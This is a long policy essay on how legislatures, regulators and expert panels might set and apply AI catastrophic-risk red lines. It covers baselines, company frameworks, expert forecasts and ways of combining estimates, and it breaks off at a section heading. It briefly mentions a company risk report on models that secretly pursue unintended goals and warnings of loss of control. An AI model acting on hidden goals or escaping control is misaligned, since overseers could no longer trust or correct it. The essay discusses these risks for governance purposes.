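| Shown by what evidence? | The regulator proves the model is dangerous | The developer proves it is not |
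| With what consequence? | Release with safeguards | No release, or no further development |

A legislature could say it had drawn a red line against catastrophic AI whether it allowed nearly every model, by always choosing the lenient answer, or almost none, by always choosing the strict one.

Experts already disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability, including biology and chemistry. The company moved persuasion out of the framework and deals with it through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) counts persuasion and discrimination among the risks that can become intolerable. Its definition includes "an unwelcome alteration of values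 and societal norms", which no test can measure until somebody decides whose views determine what is unwelcome.

The severity of the harm covered varies as much. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Capability red lines usually don't specify an acceptable probability of harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. But risk depends on more than ability, since the same model is more dangerous in a world with many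 terrorists and few vaccines. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found no major government framework in the EU, China or the United States that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

### A model that passes one limit and fails another

The following example is invented. In a country of 340 million people, somebody tries to start an epidemic once every ten years on average, and a successful attempt kills 100,000. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. A new model raises this to 1.5 per cent. The extra expected deaths are

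1/10 × 0.005 × 100,000 = 50 a year.

Suppose the legislature borrows the American nuclear goal of keeping each person's risk of prompt death below 5 in 10 million a year, and applies it to everyone. In a population of 340 million, this allows 170 deaths a year, so the model passes easily.

The legislature could instead limit how often very large disasters happen, for example to 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure Britain's Health and Safety Executive once suggested for a whole programme of reactors. The model adds a chance of 1/10 × 0.005, or 1 in 2,000 a year, that 100,000 people will die at once. This is five times the British figure, so the model would fail.

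People who prefer the limit on average deaths can argue that every life counts equally, and that a special rule for disasters may lead a country to save fewer people overall. Those who prefer the disaster limit can answer that 100,000 deaths in a few months would overwhelm the hospitals and perhaps bring down the government, while separate small accidents would let the country learn from the early ones. Both views are reasonable, and engineers could not determine whether the country should allow the model even if they knew every number in the example exactly.

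Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction between individual and societal risk limits to Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who also proposed an upper bound on reactor risk. Individual risk is a person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. Starr thought democracies use a mix of the two. A country that followed him would require an AI model to stay within both limits, but it would still have to choose a number for each.

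### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

The example compares the model with a world without AI. Many developers prefer to assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

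European transport regulators use a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This works well for trains because each new system has to match a good safety record. With AI, each release can raise the existing level of risk, and the next developer then compares its model with that higher level.

Suppose that four companies release models one after another, and each model raises the attackers' chance of success by another half a percentage point.

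| Model | Attackers' chance of success | Extra deaths a year compared with the previous model | Extra deaths a year compared with a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 2% | 50 | 100 |
| Third | 2.5% | 50 | 150 |
| Fourth | 3% | 50 | 200 |

Every model stays far below the limit of 170 when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth model exceeds the limit when compared with a world without AI. A fifth company could then release an equally dangerous model and truthfully say that it had added almost no risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a paper by Alaga and Chen that warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises undetected.

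Still, it is sensible to consider marginal risk, because a company may achieve very little by holding its model back if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the first version of its policy, it had promised to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and to pause if necessary, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI has also said that it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

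Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Rivals' models are unavoidable for one company, but not for a government that can regulate all the companies. A regulator that copied the company's baseline would be treating as fixed a risk it was supposed to control.

A regulator should therefore compare models with a fixed baseline and limit the total risk. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist it would have needed with only the best AI of 2023. The drawback is that foreign models and published weights, which a national regulator cannot recall, can use up the limit. Blocking a domestic model may then save nobody. In that case, the regulator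 could publish both the total risk and the part it can still prevent, and the legislature could decide whether to allow an exception.

### Who draws the lines now

AI companies mostly decide where to set capability red lines. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the EU announced at the same meeting that they intended to define such thresholds too. The companies have since written frameworks, but each decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

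| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lines are | Abilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons | "High" ability amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ability opens new ones | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| What happens at a line | Stronger safeguards, but a promise to delay only in some situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe enough |
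| Numerical limit on the chance of disaster | None | None | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a safety officer, and in some cases also the board and a trust | The company's leadership | The company's own governance bodies |

Anthropic gives the most detail about how it decides. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and the company publishes their reasons. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet match. If a competitor without strong safeguards is at the same level, Anthropic may still delay the model but has not promised to.

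OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how much assurance is enough. Anthropic's language is similarly vague. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely". Some readers will take this to mean a 1 in 20 chance and others 1 in 10,000.

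OpenAI applied such a framework to its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company set out the stronger safeguards it would need for a release, rather than treating the finding as a ban.

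Between the two announcements, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs, so OpenAI was not simply reducing its own burden. But when a company changes its rules as its own model reaches them, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. A regulator would also be tempted to be flexible, but it could not change a limit that the legislature had written into its mandate.

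The EU asks more of developers through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin, for example in case a model improves after testing or users get round its safeguards. They must explain why they went ahead with a release, and hold back or withdraw a model whose risk is unacceptable. But developers write the criteria themselves and, as Ziosi and colleagues report, may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability. Two companies could therefore accept very different risks and both follow the Code, if they could justify their criteria to the Commission. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but it still bases its definition of the most serious risks on its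 own framework.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk. They also say that American safety thresholds mostly came out of broad democratic deliberation. This overstates the democratic record, since Congress never voted on the nuclear safety goals. But elected politicians did appoint the commissioners who chose those goals, while an AI company's chief executive has no such connection to voters.

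The companies partly agree. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, without saying where those limits should be.

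Many experts also want somebody other than the developers to set the thresholds. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 specialists in fields such as AI safety, biological weapons and discrimination, and asked them to rate 27 ways of reducing the risks of general-purpose AI. Depending on the type of risk, between 51 and 78 per cent supported thresholds set by third parties. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Respondents were asked which measures would work, not who has the right to decide. A third party could be a parliament, but it could equally be a private auditor that voters control no more than they do the companies.

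### How much agreement on the harm settles

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. They named dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, but did not specify what level of ability, probability or test result would require a developer to stop. Leaving out these thresholds probably helped them get so many signatures. It was also proper in a way, because the signatories had no authority to set thresholds for everyone else and were asking governments to do it.

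A defender of delegation could reply that the most important red lines are hardly controversial. Nobody wants an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so experts would only be applying a judgement everyone shares.

This is convincing for lines that forbid an act. If governments agree never to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, inspectors can check who or what is able to give the order, and nobody has to agree on a probability first. A line about what a model makes possible is different, because any model that is useful to biologists probably helps a would-be attacker a little, as a good textbook does. A ban on any increase in the danger would rule out both the model and the textbook. The German Constitutional Court refused to demand absolute safety from nuclear power for much the same reason.

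Agreement on the harm settles the extreme cases. In the invented example, a model that gave attackers a 50 per cent chance of success would cause 4,900 extra deaths a year, and hardly anyone would want a company to release it. A model that raised their chance from 1 to 1.001 per cent would cause one extra death in ten years, and few people would ban it. Experts could decide both cases without further instructions. But people who abhor mass death can still disagree about the model that causes 50 deaths a year, and a regulator would be most likely to face disputes over models of that kind.

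Agreeing on the harm does even less to settle how much proof to require. Suppose researchers measured the increase from 1 to 1.5 per cent by having volunteers attempt the task with and without the model. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 7,700 people in each group, and they could not let anyone build a real weapon. They would have to test something safer and easier, such as planning a laboratory procedure, and then estimate what the result means for a real attack. Experts can disagree widely about that estimate.

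The tests can be unreliable. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Other red lines are hard to test at all. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised that threshold again, because the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly had proved hard to define.

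When the evidence is this weak, the standard of proof can determine whether a rule applies. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level on 7 August, but did not conclude that it was until 1 September. A rule that applied as soon as a developer could not rule out the danger would have taken effect 25 days earlier than one that required a positive finding. A company could publish a model's weights in that time. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

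A very strict standard could also turn a red line into a ban on all frontier models. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is working towards safety cases, but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If a regulator demanded that rigour tomorrow, developers might have to stop training. Some people would welcome a halt and others would consider it a disaster, so a regulator should not bring one about through a technical guideline on evidence.

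Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure, which they call a normative act, and that a statistical test then check whether a system stays below it. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. It suits that kind of product because it measures how often random disturbances cause a mistake. A terrorist, however, would keep trying different requests until one worked, and Levy and Perl say that their method does not cover deliberate attacks. For misuse, then, the authority could still set the limit, but experts would have to judge whether a model met it.

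### Asking the public

Legislators could use polls to learn how much AI risk people would accept. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. This is good evidence that Americans want caution, but it is little help in deciding where to draw a line, because respondents did not have to decide what would count as proof or how safe the AI would have to be.

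More precise questions would create another problem, because whoever worded them could influence the answers. A pollster could describe the model in the invented example as causing 50 expected deaths a year, or as adding a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance that 100,000 people will die. Both descriptions are accurate, but many respondents might accept the model under the first and reject it under the second. The two descriptions draw attention to different things that people care about, so these respondents would not necessarily be confused.

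A citizens' panel has time to consider both descriptions. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union, though it asked them for general advice rather than a limit on risk. Raman and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, and they consulted people from universities, companies, civil society and government on their own proposals. Such meetings collect expertise and reveal conflicts of interest, but the participants cannot speak for the public as a random sample can.

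Experts could give panel members twenty invented cases like the one above, varying the number of deaths, the benefits, the baseline and the degree of doubt, and ask which models they would allow. Members would not need to estimate an attacker's chance of success. They would question the experts, debate each case, then vote on it and explain their reasons. Legislators could then write limits that fit the answers, and experts could apply those limits to real models.

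Sixty people have no authority to bind everyone else, so the legislature would still have to approve the limits. Legislators could use the panel's votes to see which limits need the most care. If 55 members rejected a case, legislators could be fairly confident about drawing the line there. If the panel split 31 to 29, legislators should debate and vote on the matter themselves rather than let experts treat a majority of two as the will of the people.

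## Delegation when the experts disagree

After a legislature has set a limit on risk, somebody has to estimate whether a model stays within it. The usual argument for leaving that estimate to experts is that they know more than others and tend to reach similar answers when they study the same evidence. Their agreement matters because a layperson cannot check their reasoning. If nearly every engineer who inspects a bridge calls it unsafe, she should stay off it, but if the engineers are evenly split, she cannot follow them all, even though each knows more than she does.

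*Asymmetry, Disagreement and Biases* (Holst and Molander, 2018) examines the problems with relying on experts. Laypeople know too little to judge who the real experts are, yet they have to choose between them when experts disagree. Agreement isn't always reassuring, since experts can share a bias. Holst and Molander still want democracies to rely on experts, but with institutions that hold those experts to account.

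### How far estimates of AI risk diverge

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, published results from May and June 2026 in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and that 1,321 of them answered the version of the extinction question in the table.

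| Survey | What people estimated | Typical answer | Sign of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, mid-2026 | The chance by 2050 that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median expert 2% | In 2025, differences between experts made up about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | The chance by 2030 of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5% | No risk was among the top three concerns of more than 27% of experts |
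| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction |

The figure for LEAP's variation comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

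Much of the gap between 2 per cent and 21.5 per cent comes from how the questions defined a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, while LEAP asked its experts about an event that would kill about 800 million people. When LEAP asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, the median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 per cent. A regulator could therefore justify almost any decision by citing one of these numbers without its definition.

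Different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts and superforecasters debated for months and could win money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

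The institute then brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical of it, and asked them to look for the sources of their disagreement. By the end, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Their estimates for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave about a 30 per cent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over that period, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Their dispute was therefore partly about how soon AI would become dangerous.

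### How fast the estimates move

Expectations about the pace of AI have changed a great deal within 2026. Early in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved his forecast dates later, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). By April he had moved his median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

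In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4 per cent.

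Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, similarly reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. A forecast of when AI will reach some ability is not a forecast of disaster, but the two are connected. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. If the law set a limit of 5 per cent, that expert would put the risk below the limit in the slow case and above it in the rapid one. An approval based on August's forecasts could therefore have needed a review by November.

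### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree partly about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and how governments will react. Several LEAP participants expected smaller disasters to trigger protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Evidence can settle such questions, though perhaps too late to help a regulator.

Experts also disagree about methods. One forecaster may extend recent trends in AI, while another starts from how rarely anything has killed a tenth of humanity. They can agree on every published measurement and still give very different answers. Even the wording of a question can affect the answers. Three wordings of the extinction question in the 2023 survey produced medians of either 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

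The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a LEAP result, according to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked participants what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as rapid, but reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Participants could all be sure that 23 per cent of the panel would choose that description without any of them giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

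It is harder to settle who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. They might worry more if they knew more, or people who are already worried might choose to study safety. Selection can have a large effect. In a survey taken before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at about 50 per cent on average, ten times the median of the 2023 researchers. The organisers attribute much of this to who chose to attend, although they had also changed the question slightly.

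A regulator that chose experts by their record of forecasting AI progress would be listening to the people it regulates, so this method is less neutral than it might seem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about its speed but did well overall. Also, nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so someone who was right about progress may still be wrong about danger.

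Experts' values differ too. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That same week, Bryson (2026) argued in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* that elections, the climate and inequality were more pressing problems. Christiano and Bryson disagree about facts and about which problems deserve attention first.

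Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Legislators should take this warning seriously, but their view is partly a value judgement about whether the benefits are worth the danger.

Experts disagree less about some narrower dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put it at about 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain abilities. Specialists and superforecasters have tended to be fairly close on such questions. This makes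 it easier to delegate a red line on biological weapons than a general judgement about whether AI is safe.

### Why a majority of experts can be wrong

A panel can be more reliable than any of its members, even if they disagree. Condorcet, the French mathematician, proved in 1785 that this holds under certain conditions. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a model crosses a red line, and each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority on an 11-member panel will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority on a 101-member panel about 98 per cent.

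Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, that one of them is correct, and that members vote for the one they believe is correct. Each member must also be right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 members will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. For a technology without precedent, it is hard to know whether experts are right more often than wrong.

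Most importantly, the members must make their mistakes independently. Suppose they all learned the same assumption as students, and it has a 20 per cent chance of being false. If its being false would lead them all to the wrong answer, the panel can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many members join. The concerned and sceptical camps plainly don't copy each other, but people within each camp may have learned from the same teachers and papers, in which case counting their votes mostly measures the size of the camps.

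AI forecasters don't solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes risk estimates from a group of frontier language models and reports that the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters. But developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models are likely to share some mistakes. A regulator could use their forecasts as a check, though it would then rely on products of the companies it regulates.

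### Two experts and a limit of 2 per cent

When experts give probabilities instead of votes, somebody has to combine them. In a hypothetical example, the law forbids releasing any model with more than a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. One expert puts a model's chance at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. The average of the two estimates is about 10 per cent, so the regulator must block the model.

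Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are about 0.001 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016.

This converts back to a probability of about 1.6 per cent, so the regulator may approve the model even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

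Each method has a reasonable defence. The average is right if the regulator thinks the two experts are equally likely to have the correct figure. The geometric mean gives more weight to the sceptic's confidence. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the average would still be about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.16 per cent. Some people will think this responds fairly to a confident expert, and others will think it rewards overconfidence.

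Whoever appoints the panel can also affect the result.

| Panel | Average | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at 0.1%, one at 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Two experts at 0.1%, one at 20% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| One expert at 0.1%, two at 20% | 13.4% | 20% | 3.8% |

With the median or the geometric mean, a minister can decide the case by choosing the third member. The average is harder to manipulate in favour of approval, because it takes ten sceptics to outweigh one expert who says 20 per cent. But this means an opponent of the model can block it with just one alarmed expert on a panel of ten.

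The choice between median and mean also matters for real surveys. If the limit were 10 per cent, the 2023 researchers' median answer of 5 per cent would be within it, but their mean answer of 16.2 per cent would exceed it.

### What a legislature can do about it

Legislators could take the decision back, but they know less about the disputed facts than any of the experts. Tucker would keep a task political if the public's goals are unsettled, but experts who share a goal can still disagree about facts. Voting on a model doesn't establish whether the risk is 0.1 or 20 per cent. Lobbyists will also give politicians whichever estimate suits them.

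This is a strong argument against asking legislators to estimate the risk, but they can still decide some cases where the experts disagree. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a safeguard would halve its chance. The sceptic expects the safeguard to prevent 0.5 units of harm, and the other expert expects it to prevent 100. If the safeguard costs less than 0.5 in the same units, both should support it, and if it costs more than 100, both should oppose it. Experts can handle those cases without resolving their dispute. If it costs 10, the choice depends on which mistake society would rather risk, and elected representatives have the better claim to make that choice.

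A balanced panel would reduce the risk that a minister picks only experts who agree with them, but somebody must decide what balance means. Equal numbers of sceptical and concerned experts would be unfair if one view had ten times as many supporters among people who had studied the question. Allocating seats in proportion to each view's support would require counting the experts, which again raises the question of who counts as one. A legislature could specify the relevant fields and have members drawn by lot from a list of qualified people. Somebody would still have to judge who belonged on the list, but nobody could choose members for their views on a particular model.

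Publishing minority reports is easier and should be part of any scheme. The Bank of England already publishes how each member of its committee votes on interest rates. An AI panel could publish every member's estimate, the definition of disaster it uses and the evidence that would change it, much as the International AI Safety Report notes where experts disagree. Companies and campaigners would quote whichever estimate helped them, and some members might be less frank in public. But if the panel published only a single figure of 1.6 per cent, legislators would not know that none of its members believed that figure.

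In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes giving citizens a larger role through a science court, where experts with opposing views argue their case before a jury of citizens. Opposing experts have a reason to expose weaknesses in each other's arguments that a panel seeking agreement might leave alone. But the jurors would know less than the experts and might side with the better speaker.

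Pamuk's *Risk and Fear* (2021) considers when society should restrict scientific research under uncertainty. If a legislature sets a risk limit of 2 per cent, the limit is of little use when nobody can establish the probability. The legislature could enact a precautionary rule, for example that a developer may not release a model if at least a quarter of the panel puts the risk above the limit. Legislators would then have openly decided to risk blocking some safe models to stop more of the dangerous ones.

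Such a rule can be very strict. In 2023, at least 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. If a legislature had applied the quarter rule with a 10 per cent limit to advanced AI as a whole, those answers would have been enough to stop it. A legislature should work out what a precautionary rule would stop before voting for one.

Legislators should decide how to appoint the panel and combine its members' estimates before they know which company's model will benefit. They should leave the estimates to the panel and require new ones before each major release, because forecasts can change within three months. If members' estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the panel should report this to the legislature along with its verdict.

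## The line between scientific advice and political decision

Experts who leave a decision to the legislature can still influence it through the wording of their advice. For example, a panel might find that a model's safeguards failed in 3 of 100 attacks. That is a measurement, but if the panel calls the safeguards "inadequate", it has also judged how many failures are too many, and legislators may not notice.

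### Who decides what counts as science

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) for efforts to distinguish science from other activities. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for more public support for science. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and relied on experiment when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were fair, but he chose between them based on which rival he wanted to distinguish science from.

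People can call an AI rule technical or political to suit their interests. A minister who wants to avoid blame for a compute threshold can call it a technical matter. A company that expects experts to be strict and legislators to be friendly can call the same threshold political.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees of scientists that advise American regulators on matters such as air pollution and medicines, and found that advisers and agencies negotiate what counts as science. For an air quality standard, for example, agency staff may propose a range of limits, scientists comment on it, and the head of the agency picks a number within it. Choosing the range is partly a policy decision, but the scientists' approval makes it easier to defend as science. Jasanoff found that these arrangements worked best politically when they left both sides some room to negotiate.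 But voters can't easily tell who made which choice.

David Guston's answer is the "boundary organisation", which involves both scientists and politicians and is accountable to both. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from the 1970s, is one example. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its staff usually set out several policy options without recommending one. Neither party could easily use the office against the other, and its experts had to produce work that other scientists respected.

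### The 2°C climate limit

In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. An advisory council to the German government proposed a temperature limit in 1995. It estimated that the global average temperature had not exceeded 16.1°C in the geological period that shaped today's environment, and added half a degree as a margin. The resulting limit was about 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature. The 16.1°C was a scientific estimate, but no measurement could show that half a degree was the right margin.

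European Union ministers adopted a 2°C limit on global warming in 1996. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, presenting the limit as a scientific finding. Reto Knutti and colleagues objected in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016) that no scientific assessment had shown 2°C to be safe.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. It wrote in 2001 that deciding what counts as dangerous is a value judgement. In 2018 it estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Those figures do not show how much a society should pay to save the reefs.

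Even a government that has chosen 2°C must decide how sure it wants to be of staying below it. In 2021 the IPCC published estimates of how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit from 2020 onwards, each for a different chance of staying below that limit. The last column assumes that emissions stay at about 40 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Remaining emissions | Years until they run out |
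|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 billion tonnes | 34 |
| 67% | 1,150 billion tonnes | 29 |
| 83% | 900 billion tonnes | 22 |

The IPCC left the choice to governments by listing several probabilities. If it had published only the middle row, many readers would have taken 29 years as the scientific answer.

Calling the 2°C limit scientific probably helped governments agree on it. But it made small island states, which could lose land at that level of warming, seem to be arguing with science when they were arguing about whose losses mattered. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they won a promise that governments would also try to keep warming to 1.5°C.

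### Four bodies that advise on AI

Four public bodies now give scientific advice on frontier AI. Their founders drew the line between advice and decision in different places.

| Body | What it may decide | What it must not recommend | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The content of the report | Any policy | The UK government commissioned the chair, who chooses the writers |
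| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The content of its reports and briefs | Any particular policy, and it must leave out military AI | The UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| UK AI Security Institute | How to test the models companies share | It may suggest changes to companies but not determine regulation | The UK government |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Whether to alert the European Commission to a model | Nothing specific, since advice is part of its job | The European Commission |

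#### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require it to be neutral on policy. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on content. Governments nominate advisers, who can have their disagreements noted in footnotes or an appendix.

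The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a value judgement about reliability when it says that current techniques can reduce AI failures, "but not to the level required in many high-stakes settings". Few people would dispute that judgement for air traffic control. In a hospital short of doctors, it is less clear how reliable a system must be before using it is better than making patients wait.

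The choice of topics also involves values. The previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They had sensible reasons, since uncertainty about those risks is high and the UN panel covers broader concerns. But a minister who read only this report would learn a lot about biological weapons and little about biased hiring software.

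#### The UN panel

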